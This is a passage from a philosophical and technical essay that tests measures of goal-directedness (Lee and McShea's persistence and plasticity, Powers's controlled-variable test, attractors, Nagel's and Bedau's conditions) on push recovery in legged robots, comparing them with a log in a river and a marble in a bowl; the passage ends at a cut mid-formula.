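Braithwaite requires only that the goal be reached under varied conditions, while Sommerhoff requires a response that fits each condition and Nagel requires an organization of parts that produces the fit. The replayed gait regains its speed after several different mild pushes, so it is plastic in Braithwaite's sense. But its joint targets don't vary with the push, so there is no directive correlation in Sommerhoff's sense at the level of those targets.

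### Two formulas, a bacterium and a fingertip

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, set aside the search for a definition and asked how one could measure the two properties in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They measure persistence by cutting a path into moves and counting the moves that bring the object closer to its goal:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

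N is the number of moves, G is the number that go toward the goal, and R is the share that would go toward the goal by chance. An object that wanders at random has a P of about 0, and one that moves toward the goal every time has a P of 1. R is 0.5 on a line without barriers, because half of random moves go toward the goal. R changes near a wall because the wall blocks some moves.

The formula does not refer to any particular disturbance. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance just moves the object somewhere else, and that persistence is therefore a tendency to head for the goal from wherever the object is.

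Their measure of plasticity departs further from Nagel. He asked whether a system can reach its goal from various starting points, but on a line or a plane even a random walk gets there eventually. They therefore ask how much longer the path becomes as the starting point moves further away. One plots the length of the path against the starting distance, fits a straight line and takes its slope S:

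Q = 1/S

An object that always heads straight for its goal has S = 1 and Q = 1. If an object travels two extra metres for each extra metre of distance, its Q is 0.5.

The first demonstration used recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position every half second and divided the channel into eleven bands, most containing roughly 25,000 moves. Across most of the channel, about 52% of the moves went toward the higher concentration, which gives a P of around 0.04. To measure plasticity, they drew a goal line across the channel and used only the bacteria that reached it. The slope was 1.40 for one line and 1.99 for another further up the gradient, so Q was 0.71 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

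In the second demonstration, a person used one finger to search for a heat source hidden under a metal plate, moving from point to point on a 17-by-9-inch grid. The source was in a new place in each of the forty runs. On average, the person first felt the heat from about 10 cm away. P was between 0.39 and 0.48 within that distance, and between 0.09 and 0.26 from there out to about 30 cm. Each extra unit of starting distance added 5.7 steps, which gives a Q of only 0.18. Even a perfect searcher would have scored somewhat below 1, because the rules forbade diagonal moves.

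So the bacterium scores higher than the person on plasticity but lower on persistence. Lee and McShea put little weight on the comparison because the two tasks have so little in common, but they take it as a sign that the two measures are partly independent. Their example is someone who keeps a goal constantly in mind but approaches it in tiny zigzags, which is persistent but inefficient.

In the heat experiment, the person still did better than chance beyond the range of the heat, apparently by covering the plate systematically and avoiding the edges. That is a sensible way to find something that gives no signal yet, and it looks more like goal pursuit than following a gradient does. But it complicates measuring goal pursuit this way. Lee and McShea treat it as a bias that makes R too low, and say that one could in principle correct for it.

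### From distance to velocity error

The measures also work outside physical space. Lee and McShea mention a house with a thermostat, where the temperature moves along a scale. For a walking robot, the position is its speed, the goal is the commanded speed, and the distance from the goal is the size of the velocity error. The measures assume that an object's way of responding stays the same throughout, and a frozen policy meets this condition better than a living thing does.

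A walking robot's speed rises and falls even when nobody pushes it. In each step, the body typically slows down as it rises over the supporting foot, then speeds up again. A count based on the raw speed would record this rhythm as a long series of moves toward and away from the goal. Averaging the speed over a full stride, which lasts 0.8 seconds at 2.5 steps a second, avoids this.

Until a full stride has passed since the push, the average still includes some speed from before it. In the simplified velocity model, with its time constant of 0.5 seconds, a push that adds 1 m/s leaves an average error of 0.50 m/s over the first stride, so the first usable average captures only half of the disturbance. After another stride the average error is down to 0.10 m/s. A single push therefore yields very little data, and an experimenter has to pool many pushes.

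The sampling interval matters as well, because P does not reflect how large each move is. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) uses an imaginary stone to object to a different definition of goals. The stone falls toward the centre of the Earth, except that every five seconds it jumps almost the whole remaining way to the Moon, where it arrives after three jumps. If one samples its position every half second, 27 of the 30 moves go toward the Earth, so P is 0.8 for the Earth and −0.8 for the Moon. If one samples every five seconds, every move goes toward the Moon. A robot that drifts off between large corrective steps would cause the same problem on a smaller scale, so two values of P are comparable only if the intervals are the same.

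Finally, one needs a rule for when to stop counting. Lee and McShea stop when the object arrives, but that would be too early here because a robot can pass through the commanded speed and keep slowing down, as the one with a half-second feedback delay does. It is safer to stop once the robot's averaged speed has stayed within, say, 0.1 m/s of the command for a whole stride. Counting for too long also distorts the result, because in steady walking the small remaining errors grow about as often as they shrink.

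Here is a worked example with invented numbers. An experimenter pushes a robot ten times and takes four intervals of 0.2 seconds from each recovery. The error shrinks in 34 of the 40 intervals. With R = 0.5:

P = (34/40 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

If the experimenter added another 40 intervals of steady walking, 20 of them with a shrinking error, P would drop to 0.35 even though the recoveries were the same.

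To measure plasticity, the experimenter varies the strength of the push. The path length is the sum of all rises and falls in the averaged speed before the robot settles. The table gives the median path length for each starting error, again with invented numbers.

| Starting error (m/s) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median path (m/s) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

A straight line through the origin fits these values with a slope of 1.2, so Q is 1/1.2, or 0.83. If a robot starts 0.5 m/s too fast and its speed changes by 0.6 m/s in total, it has overshot the target speed by about 0.05 m/s and come back. A slow reaction lowers Q much more. In the simplified model with a half-second delay, the speed oscillates before it settles, and its changes add up to about 2.9 times the starting error, so Q is about 0.34.

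Q excludes falls because a robot that falls never completes its path, just as the bacteria that never reached the line gave no path length. A policy that fell after half of its pushes could still score 0.83 on the other half, so a value of Q means little without the share of falls.

### The same robot with its joints held still

Setting R to 0.5 compares the robot with an object whose speed changes at random. A robot's speed doesn't change at random after a push, because its feet rub against the floor and its springy joints absorb some of the shock, so the body loses speed even when nobody is controlling it. R is supposed to cover everything that steers the object except the goal, so it should include these passive effects.

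One can measure them by giving the same robot the same pushes while its joint targets stay fixed at whatever they were when the push came. Say that a push from behind raises the speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The stiffened robot skids or tips to a halt, so its velocity error shrinks until it passes 1 m/s and then grows again. If the error shrinks in 28 of 40 intervals, R is 0.7, and the walking robot's 34 good intervals are now worth only

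P = (0.85 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.50

A robot with fixed joint targets won't start walking again after a push from the front brings it to a stop, so R is about 0, and the same 34 out of 40 give a P of 0.85. Combining the two push directions would hide this difference. Lee and McShea recommend separate calculations wherever the surroundings act differently on the object, and the direction of a push seems a clear case.

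The replayed gait is another possible baseline. Using it would also remove the effect of step length and timing on speed, leaving only what the policy adds by reacting.

### A log in a river scores higher

In the simplified velocity model without a delay, the error shrinks in every interval after a push, so G equals N and P is 1 for any R below 1. The speed never overshoots, so the path is as long as the starting error and Q is also 1.

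The model's equation also describes much simpler things than robots, such as a log floating down a river at the current's speed of 1 m/s. If someone shoves the log forward, drag from the water slows it back to 1 m/s. If someone holds it back and lets go, the current brings it back up to speed. It doesn't overshoot in either case. Measured against the chance baseline, the log has perfect persistence and perfect plasticity, higher than the invented robot's scores (0.70 and 0.83) and far higher than those of the person with a finger on the metal plate.

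Changing the baseline helps a little. A log has no controller to switch off, so it behaves identically to its baseline, which makes R equal to 1 and leaves the formula dividing zero by zero. The walking robot keeps its score because its motors and network affect how it behaves. But any machine with a controller that can be disconnected would also keep its score, including a steam engine with a Watt governor. With this baseline, P measures how much the controller contributes to the recovery, but not whether the controller is pursuing a goal.

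Lee and McShea set no value above which a system counts as goal-directed. They say their measures can't be used to decide whether a system is goal-directed, though they leave open that someone may find a threshold one day. They also point out that you have to know where the goal is to count moves toward it. The measures are better suited to comparisons, and one that they suggest is between successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. For a legged robot, you could compare two policies under the same pushes, or one policy under pushes from the front and from the side.

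### Toes, trunk and steps

Nagel's definition of plasticity included both different starting positions and alternative paths, but Q covers only the starting positions. A plot of the robot's speed after a push doesn't show how the robot regained that speed. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* criticizes experiments on animals for a similar omission. It points out that a Skinner box records each press of the lever but not how the animal reached it or which paw it used, so the record leaves out the variation that would suggest a goal.

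A humanoid has three main ways to deal with a push, which physiologists also describe in people. The gentlest is to press down with the toes or heel, which moves the centre of pressure under the foot so that the ground pushes the body back. If the foot extends 0.12 m in front of the ankle and the centre of mass is 0.7 m up, the pendulum model gives a limit of 0.45 m/s for a standing robot. Above that speed, the capture point lies beyond the toes, and pressing harder only lifts the heel.

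The robot can also swing its trunk. When someone pushes it from behind, it bends forward quickly at the hips, and the reaction through the legs drives the hips back. For a 50 kg robot whose hips deliver 100 N·m for 0.2 seconds and then brake for another 0.2 seconds, this raises the limit to about 0.66 m/s. The movement also uses most of the trunk's available range of motion, because a trunk with a moment of inertia of 4 kg·m² turns by 57 degrees.

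Beyond that, the robot has to step. It can also combine methods. For a body moving at 1 m/s, pressing on the toes while the leg swings moves the required foothold from 0.82 m ahead to 0.57 m ahead. All of these figures are calculations for an idealized body, and a real policy blends the movements without any rule for when to use each.

Spoljaric and colleagues recorded another kind of adjustment in their quadruped. One of their policies sets the stiffness of each leg, on a scale from 20 to 60, as well as the joint targets. In one simulated trial, a force of 190 N hit the trunk from the front left. The policy stiffened the legs on the far side and relaxed those on the near side, and the robot stayed up, whereas it fell under the two policies with fixed stiffness. A single trial can't show that the change in stiffness prevented the fall. On the real robot, the same policy raised the stiffness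 when the researchers added a 5 kg load, which was more than it had carried in training, and lowered it when they removed the load. The robot walked properly throughout.

How much this shows about plasticity depends on what counts as an alternative. A frozen policy never has two options in the same situation. It presses with its toes after a weak push and steps after a strong one because the inputs differ. Similarly, the marble rolls left or right depending on which side of the bowl it starts from. The robot's movements are far more varied, use different parts of the body, and match the circumstances as Sommerhoff described. They show that the policy has a large repertoire, but not that it would switch methods if the usual one failed, for example because a leg was locked.

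### Looking for the field

McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, explains persistence and plasticity by arguing that in practically every known case an outside *field* guides the object. By a field he means a physical structure that is larger than the object, present over a wide area and stable for much longer than the object takes to move. The sound spreading from a ship guides a homing torpedo, and the Earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle back to the beach where it hatched. Wherever a current carries the turtle, the magnetic field is there and supplies information about the way home that the turtle's brain could not supply by itself.

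McShea contrasts this with the feedback loop of 1943. He accepts its engineering account of how a torpedo works, but he thinks the loop from sensor to controller to rudder draws attention away from the sound outside. He offers his theory as a claim about how goal-directed systems are built, not as a definition. He allows that other designs are possible but expects them to be fragile. His example is a car that carries out a stored list of turns and pedal movements with no outside guidance, so the slightest error ruins the trip. The replayed gait closely resembles that car.

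Gravity is easy to identify as the field for part of the robot's recovery. It is present everywhere, hardly changes, and gives the robot a reference direction for staying upright. The policy receives that direction as an input.

The commanded speed is harder to fit into McShea's account, which puts the source of direction outside the robot. If the speed arrives by radio, the signal fills the surrounding space, but it carries the same number everywhere and no information about how far the robot is from its goal. If the number is stored on board, the robot still recovers from pushes with the radio switched off, and nothing outside it specifies the goal. The ground is perhaps the best candidate for an outside source, because it is large and stable, lies under the robot wherever a push sends it, and provides information about the actual speed through the feet. Yet the ground doesn't favour 1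 m/s over any other speed, so the robot's guidance is partly outside and partly inside. McShea's account better suits a robot that is heading for a place, because position signals from satellites or beacons can guide it from anywhere in the area.

The field account allows for simple systems. McShea accepts that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to some degree, and the log would qualify in the same way. He suggests that a fuller measure could also include the complexity of the field and how precisely the object can follow it. The river is much larger than the log, surrounds it wherever it drifts and keeps flowing at 1 m/s, so a single outside structure both sets the log's speed and restores it, which is not true of the robot.

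## Finding which state the robot returns to

Counting moves toward a goal requires choosing the goal first, and so far that has been the commanded speed. This choice needs checking, because a robot that recovers from a shove regains its balance, usual height and step rate as well as its speed. Other things may never recover; for example, the robot may not return to its original position on the floor.

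Biologists use the term *equifinality* for reaching the same end state from different initial states. In the 1890s the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete but smaller larva. He eventually decided that no machine could do this and that living things must contain a guiding factor outside physics. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy thought ordinary physics was enough, because an organism constantly exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, and a system that does so can settle into the same steady state from many different initial states.

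Francis Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2023), restates the idea in terms of dynamical systems. An *attractor* is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system moves toward and then stays in. Its *basin* is the set of states from which the system reaches the attractor. Heylighen proposes that a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium, so the system recovers from any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. He thinks this accounts for equifinality, persistence and plasticity.

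For a robot walking at 1 m/s on a flat floor, the attractor is the steady stride, a cycle of postures that repeats every two steps, or 0.8 seconds. Lying on the floor is also an attractor if the robot can't get up, and a fall moves the robot from one basin of attraction to the other.

### Mapping pushes and falls

Nobody can map the whole basin, because describing the posture and motion of a humanoid with 29 joints at one instant takes about 70 numbers, and each could start anywhere in its range. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with Lenia, a simulated grid in which some patterns hold their shape as they glide. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, they mapped only the part of the basin that one kind of disturbance can reach.

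For a robot, the usual slice is a map of pushes. The experimenter varies the push's size, direction and timing within the stride, and records whether the robot recovers or falls. Ten sizes, twelve directions and eight moments in the stride make 960 combinations. Repeating each one 20 times takes 19,200 pushes, which a simulator running 4,096 robots in parallel can complete in five batches.

Published maps are coarser than this. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes more than 300 pushes on a two-legged robot called Bolt, from all around its base, and plots the largest impulse it withstood in each 45-degree sector. Bolt coped better with pushes from the back and sides than from the front. One corner looked unusually strong, but the paper attributes this to too few pushes there. Each of the eight sectors received only about 40 pushes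 on average, and the largest push survived is little evidence of how often the robot survives pushes of that size. For scale, the paper mentions an impulse of 4% of the robot's weight acting for one second, which would change the speed of a robot of any mass by about 0.4 m/s.

Spoljaric and colleagues kept data from both falls and recoveries and used a classifier to draw the boundary between them. But they timed each push at random within a one-second window, so their plot mixes pushes from different moments in the stride.

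How soon the free foot lands after the push matters a good deal. In the pendulum model of foot placement, suppose the starting position is the same as before and the foot can land at most 0.6 m away. If it lands 0.3 seconds after the push, the robot can stop from a speed of up to 0.73 m/s. If it lands after 0.1 seconds, the limit rises to 1.55 m/s because the body has had less time to fall. A real robot would gain less than these figures suggest, because its leg would also have less time to reach the landing point.

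How a robot can recover from a sideways push depends on which foot is free to step. A robot standing on its right foot can easily step to the left, but a push to the right forces its left leg to cross over. Many controllers prevent this to keep the legs from colliding. Egle, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model-Based Step Adaptation for Push Recovery through Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to adjust step timing and the area in which a footstep planner may place steps, so that the legs can cross when the path is clear. In one simulated trial, their humanoid recovered from a sideways push of 800 N lasting 0.1 seconds by crossing its legs and changing its step timing.

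The basin also depends on what counts as having returned. Zhao and colleagues tested how the direction and size of a push affect whether their robot keeps a loose payload on its tray. A push that knocks the payload off may not disrupt the robot's walking, so it can fall inside the basin for walking but outside the basin for carrying the payload.

### Back to its speed but not to its place

In the simplified velocity model, a 1 m/s shove carries the robot an extra half metre, and this displacement remains after the speed error is gone. A change in direction also persists. If the shove turns the robot by 10 degrees and the commanded turning rate is zero, the policy stops the turning but doesn't turn the robot back. After another 10 metres of walking, the robot is 1.7 m off its original line.

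So the robot is equifinal with respect to velocity but not place or path. Whether it returns to the same state depends on which variable defines the state.

The difference comes from the policy's inputs. Joint angles, tilt, turning rate and velocity relative to the body are the same wherever the robot stands in a flat hall and whichever way it faces. A network that receives only these inputs gives the same joint targets in all those cases, so it can't steer back to a place or a compass direction. A policy that receives the last second of observations could in principle undo a turn that happened within that second, but after that its inputs no longer include the turn.

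Cool and colleagues found the same split in Lenia and call it partial equifinality. They distorted a gliding pattern by making small patches of the grid invisible to it. Many patterns regained their shape but glided off in a new direction. They were equifinal in shape, but their heading was what Cool and colleagues call a free variable, one that can change without the pattern leaving its attractor. Heading changed by a large amount only when the recovery was long and the pattern was badly distorted, close to breaking up. If robots are similar, the pushes that almost topple them should also leave the largest turns. This would be easy to check by recording heading as well as falls in the trials that produce a push map.

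Some velocity-tracking systems correct heading with an outer loop, a short program that compares the robot's heading with a desired one and sets the commanded turning rate accordingly. Suppose the commanded rate per second is half the heading error. If a shove turns the robot by 10 degrees, its heading recovers with a time constant of two seconds. At 1 m/s, the robot drifts 0.35 m sideways while turning back, then continues parallel to its original path. With the loop, the robot also regains its heading, but it still doesn't return to that path.

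### Policies trained to reach a place

If a policy's inputs determine what a robot can return to, a policy that receives a target position should return the robot to that position. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot with such a policy. It received the target's position relative to the robot's body and the time left to get there. The task reward came only in the last second of a six-second episode and was 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance to the target in metres. It did not depend on the robot's route or speed, so standing on the target always earned 1 and standing half a metre away always earned 0.8.

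If a shove carries this robot half a metre past its target, the command it receives changes because the target is now half a metre behind it. The robot should then come back if enough time is left. It would probably turn round first, since every policy in the study learned to walk in only one direction and tended to turn rather than walk backwards. Rudin and colleagues tested their policies on stairs, gaps and obstacles, but they report no trial in which they pushed a robot off its target and watched it return.

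To steer the robot with a joystick, the researchers kept the target always three metres ahead of it and held the remaining time constant. The robot then walked continuously, at a speed that depended on the time setting. A shove that moves the robot half a metre also moves the target half a metre, so the robot has no fixed place to return to. With the same frozen weights, the robot can therefore regain a place or only a speed, depending on how the target is updated, so its goal can't be identified from the weights alone.

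A later experiment combines pushes with a fixed place. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task in which a quadruped must stay standing near its starting point while random pushes hit its trunk. Its inputs include its distance from that point and the direction back. The robot succeeded in 55% of trials, meaning that it survived to the end with an average position error below 10 cm. A robot that only regained its velocity would soon fail, since one shove of 1 m/s leaves it half a metre away in the simplified model. The 55% is therefore reasonable evidence of returning to a place, although it doesn't separate failures due to falls from those due to drift. The policy also received the force of each push as an input, which most real robots can't measure.

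### Guess, disturb, compare

An attractor holds many quantities steady at once, and the attractor account doesn't pick one of them as the goal. William Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, a 1989 collection of his papers, describes a procedure for narrowing them down. He calls it the test for the *controlled variable*, the quantity that a system's actions protect from disturbance. It goes as follows:

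1. Guess a variable.
2. Apply a disturbance that would change it, and work out how large the change would be if nothing resisted.
3. Measure the actual change. If it is about as large as predicted, drop the guess. If it is much smaller, keep the guess for now.
4. Find a rival guess that would have passed so far, and choose a new disturbance that affects the two differently.
5. Block the system's means of sensing the variable and check that the protection disappears.

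In one of Powers's experiments, a person faced a screen with four cursors. Each drifted up and down under its own random disturbance, and a single handle moved all four, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. The person chose one cursor and held it still. To find out which, Powers compared the variance each cursor would have had if the handle movements were unrelated to its disturbance with the variance it actually had:

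S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

Over a long run, S is near zero for an uncontrolled cursor. For the chosen cursor, S was typically between −4 and −9, meaning the cursor moved only a fifth to a tenth as much as expected. Covering that cursor with a strip of cardboard ended the control, while covering the other cursors made no difference.

The first three steps might look like this for a 50 kg robot commanded to walk at 1 m/s. The 12 mm is an invented example of what an experimenter might measure while holding the joint targets still.

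| Guess | Disturbance | Change if nothing resists | Result if the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | A rope pulls backwards with 30 N | 1.2 m/s slower after 2 s | A much smaller loss of speed |
| Body height | 5 kg load on the trunk | Trunk sinks 12 mm | Trunk sinks much less |
| Upright trunk | Floor tilts by 10° | Trunk tilts by 10° | Trunk stays nearly vertical |
| Foot timing | Something holds one foot back for 0.1 s | All later steps land 0.1 s late | Later steps catch up with the old rhythm |

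Speed should pass for any policy that tracks its commanded speed well. Height probably passes too, at least for the variable-stiffness policy of Spoljaric and colleagues, which stiffened the legs under an added load. Stiffer legs sag less, but the robot might have been maintaining something else that sagging affects, such as foot clearance.

The robot of Zhao and colleagues was trained to tilt its back during acceleration to the angle where no force acts on the payload along the tray, which is 5.8 degrees at 1 m/s². At a steady speed this target keeps the tray level, so steady walking can't distinguish it from a target of keeping the back horizontal. Tilting the floor can't either, as long as the speed is constant. To tell the two targets apart, the experimenter has to speed the robot up.

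Foot timing is the least likely to recover after a push. Unless a policy receives a clock signal, its inputs don't include when the next step was originally due, so a delay of 0.1 seconds should persist just as the half metre does. The controller of Egle and colleagues changes the timing of its steps to survive hard pushes, which suggests that balance takes priority over timing.

Powers's subjects could hold only one aspect of the display steady at a time, because the handle moved in only one way. A robot with a dozen or more joints can hold several variables steady at once, so more than one guess may remain. Step 5 is also harder to do on a robot, because replacing the tilt reading with a constant may make it fall over, and it would then hold neither its tilt nor its speed steady.

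A reflex can pass the test. *Living Control Systems*, a review of honeybee behaviour with the same title as Powers's book, applies the same theory to the knee jerk. The tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, which contracts against the stretch, so the kick protects the muscle's length. The test identifies what a response protects, but it doesn't show whether the response would change if protecting that variable became pointless.

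### When the pull doesn't stop

Most push studies use very short forces. A force that lasts reveals something different. With k = 100 N·s/m, the simplified velocity model settles where the correcting force equals the pull:

speed error = 30 N / 100 N·s/m = 0.3 m/s

The robot walks at 0.7 m/s for as long as the rope pulls, so the attractor has moved. On Powers's approach, though, the robot is still controlling its speed, if imperfectly, because a 30 N pull would have slowed a body that didn't resist by 1.2 m/s within two seconds and by more after that.

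A stronger correction shrinks the error without removing it. Powers gives the example of a driver holding a car door against a steady force of 5 kg. If the driver pulls with 1 kg for every degree of error, the door moves by 5 degrees, and at 10 kg per degree it moves by half a degree. Making k ten times larger for the robot would leave an error of 0.03 m/s, but the robot would tolerate much less delay.

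To remove the error completely, the controller has to accumulate it over time:

m · dv/dt = −k(v − v*) − c · (sum of past velocity error) + F

Here the sum grows while the robot is too slow and stops changing only when the speed is exactly right. With c = 50 N/m, the robot returns to 1 m/s under the 30 N pull, but by then it has fallen 0.6 m behind schedule. The sum stays at 0.6 m, and multiplying it by c gives the 30 N needed to offset the pull.

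Adding up velocity error over time gives distance, so this controller also behaves differently after a brief shove. When a shove from behind adds 1 m/s, the robot brakes, passes the commanded speed after one second, slows to 0.86 m/s after two, and ends up where it would have been without the shove. In any linear model, the distance left over per newton-second of shove equals the speed error per newton of steady pull (0.01 in both cases for the original model), so if one is zero, the other is too. An experimenter can therefore test whether a controller corrects for accumulated error either by pulling the robot steadily with a rope and measuring its speed, or by shoving it and using marks on the floor to measure its final displacement. On a real robot the two results would agree only approximately, and only for pushes small enough not to change its gait much.

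The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established for linear systems in the 1970s, covers this problem in general. To cancel a lasting disturbance completely, even when the machine differs slightly from its specification, the feedback loop must contain something that can reproduce the disturbance's pattern over time. A constant pull requires a stored quantity that keeps its value when the error is zero, and a pull that swings back and forth every two seconds requires an internal oscillation with the same period. The word "model" implies very little here, since the sum in the equation above is a single number that would be the same whether the pull came from a rope, a headwind or a slope.

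A typical policy network has no memory of its own, but it can still accumulate error if it receives its last output as an input, as many do. If the network repeats that output and adds a small correction at each step, fifty times a second, the output carries a running total of the error. Whether a given policy has learned to do this has to be tested, and training against only brief pushes does little to reward it.

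### Speed or balance?

A serious objection to naming velocity as the controlled variable is that the policy may stabilize only an upright posture. Perhaps the speed comes back because an upright robot resumes the gait that matches its command. The training gives this some support, because a fall reduces the reward far more than a stagger does. The restricted policy of Belli and colleagues, which settled into standing still, kept its balance without regulating its speed.

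Training can also favor speed over posture. Zhao and colleagues trained walking first and tray levelling second because they expected that, in joint training, the plentiful reward for speed would outweigh the sparser reward for posture, and the robot would keep moving without levelling the tray. So there is probably no answer that holds for all policies.

Posture might also be a means of controlling velocity. To brake at 2 m/s², as the simplified model does just after the shove, a robot has to get its feet ahead of its centre of mass, so that the line from feet to centre of mass leans back by about 11 degrees. Powers thought that organisms have levels of control systems, with higher systems acting by changing the target values of lower ones. A robot that worked like this would control its lean at every moment, but the target lean would depend on the velocity error. Principia Cybernetica's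 *Goal-directedness*, by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, instead allows a goal to be a set of acceptable states, such as a body temperature between 35 and 40 °C. The robot's goal might then be any speed near the commanded one, combined with any tilt short of a fall.

To separate speed from posture, an experimenter can make it impossible to maintain both, much as Powers did by linking four cursors to one handle. In simulation, a virtual spring too strong for the hips to resist could tilt the trunk forward by 20 degrees for every metre per second above 0.5 m/s. The trunk would then lean by 10 degrees at the commanded 1 m/s and be upright only at 0.5 m/s. A policy that holds its speed keeps walking at 1 m/s with a tilted trunk. One that holds its posture slows to 0.5 m/s, and one that compromises by settling at 0.7 m/s has a speed error of 0.3 m/s and a tilt of 4 degrees. If the spring is changed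 to tilt the trunk twice as far at each speed, the first policy's speed should stay the same and the third's should move closer to 0.5 m/s.

The slower speeds would be uninformative if the robot were unable to walk at 1 m/s with a tilted trunk. A controller trained to walk in that position, on the same simulated body, would show whether the body can do this. The tilts also have to stay within the range the original policy was trained on, or the experiment may only measure how the policy performs in an unfamiliar posture.

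## Ruling out mere equilibrium: the marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl also seems to have a variable of the kind such an experiment picks out. A steady push from a finger moves the marble a little way up the side, and it rolls back to the bottom when the push stops. It returns after pushes of many sizes and from any direction, so it is persistent and plastic, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such cases the *equilibrium problem*, and he thinks no account based on persistence and plasticity alone can solve it.

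Excluding everything that settles into an equilibrium from goal pursuit would go too far. A mammal's kidneys take water out of its blood and its muscles release water into it, which keeps the blood's water content at about 90%, and most people would call that a goal. Nagel rejected calling the marble goal-directed because almost every process would then be goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that we would also attribute the wrong goals to faulty machines. If a damaged hip made a walking robot return to the same slow circle after every push, walking in circles would count as its goal.

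### A log regains the speed of the river

A marble comes to rest and a walking robot keeps moving, but that can't be the difference, because a log in a river keeps moving too. If the water's drag on it is proportional to the difference between their speeds, Newton's second law gives

m · dv/dt = −c(v − u) + F

where u is the speed of the current, c the strength of the drag and F any other force. This is the simplified velocity model with c in place of k and u in place of v*. When someone shoves a 50 kg log with c = 100 N·s/m from 1 to 2 m/s, it therefore loses the extra speed exactly as the robot did.

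Drag on a real log grows more nearly with the square of the speed difference, so the end of the recovery is slower. If the drag is again 100 N at a difference of 1 m/s, the log is still 0.2 m/s too fast after two seconds. But a real robot's correction isn't exactly proportional either, so this is no reason to treat the log and the robot differently.

The log even responds to something like a command, slowing down where the river widens and the current drops to 0.5 m/s. The equations differ only in what the letters stand for. The log's c comes from the shape of the wood and the properties of water, and u is the speed of the water around it. The robot's k sums up the effect of a network, motors and legs, and v* is a number the network receives.

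### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel thought marbles and pendulums were too simple to have goals. He required the variables governing a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. For an ideal marble in a bowl, its position alone determines the force that pushes it back. Nagel didn't say clearly which variables he meant, so Bedau considers several readings.

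On the most literal reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes the ideal marble and the ideal pendulum. It still admits a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, or from a drifting balloon, where gravity weakens slightly with height, though neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Nearly all real pendulums have some such complication, so the condition excludes little beyond textbook examples. The walking policy meets it because its recovery depends on the command, the slope, the floor and the load, but a floating log that soaks up water also meets it.

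Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't rule out mere equilibrium. Bedau considers this requirement because kidneys and muscles both restore the blood's state, while only gravity restores the rubber-band pendulum's. Bedau's counterexample is a steel pendulum bob that swings above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to its lowest point, but adding a magnet doesn't create a goal. A walking robot easily meets the requirement with its toes, trunk, steps and springy joints, but so does the log when a 1 m/s wind blows down the river, because air and water then both drag it back to 1 m/s.

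The robot's toes, trunk and step also work together, unlike gravity and the magnet. This suggests requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated, which is the most promising repair for the robot. For example, pressing on the toes shortens the step the robot needs, so a good recovery has to match the step to the toe pressure.

Bedau rejects the condition because it excludes the blood. The kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood's water content and not directly to one another, so they are no better coordinated than gravity and the magnet. The robot's policy is hard to classify for the same reason. An engineer could replace the network with twenty-nine copies, one for each joint, and use only one output from each. Each joint would then have its own controller, responding to the same sensor readings, and the robot would move exactly as before. If the single network is coordinated and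 the twenty-nine copies are not, the condition depends on a difference in wiring that doesn't affect the robot's behaviour.

### Unhooking the governor

On another reading of Nagel, the correction must be independent of the disturbance. This condition excludes the marble and all the pendulums, because the forces that push them back depend on their displacement. However, it also excludes nearly everything with a goal, since a persistent system is one whose corrections match its disturbances. In the simplified velocity model, a shove of 50 N·s produces a braking force of 100 N, and half the shove produces half the force. A policy that recovers well therefore fails the condition. The replayed gait comes closest to passing, because its joint targets are the same whatever the push.

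Nagel later revised the condition in response to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, requiring disturbance and correction to be independent *apart from* the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was Watt's governor. When it is disconnected from the steam engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Speed and spread depend on each other only because someone has joined the parts, not because of a law of nature.

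The policy passes this version, because the velocity error no longer affects the joint targets if an experimenter holds them still. But Bedau points out that the marble passes too, because nothing pushes it back after someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides. Turning the bowl upside down makes the parallel with the robot even closer. The marble then rolls away from the centre, just as a robot with the sign of its correction reversed would speed up after a push from behind. In both cases the restoring force depends on an arrangement that could have been different.

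Bedau also considers requiring that the causal connection between disturbance and correction be complex or indirect. He imagines a pendulum with a rubber band, a balloon, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a temperature that depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is now very indirect, but the device is still a pendulum. The walking robot meets this requirement because sensors, many thousands of network weights and a set of motors lie between the push and the correction. A robot with an untrained network meets it for the same reason, even though it falls over.

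### Walking down a slope without a controller

Nobody has built Bedau's more elaborate pendulums, but engineers have built machines that walk without a controller, and their behaviour is much closer to the robot's. The simplest model of them is a wagon wheel without its rim, which rolls down a slope from spoke to spoke. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, works out its motion. With eight spokes one metre long on a slope of 8.6 degrees, the speed of the hub just after each spoke lands follows the rule

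next speed² = ½ × (present speed² + 2.24)

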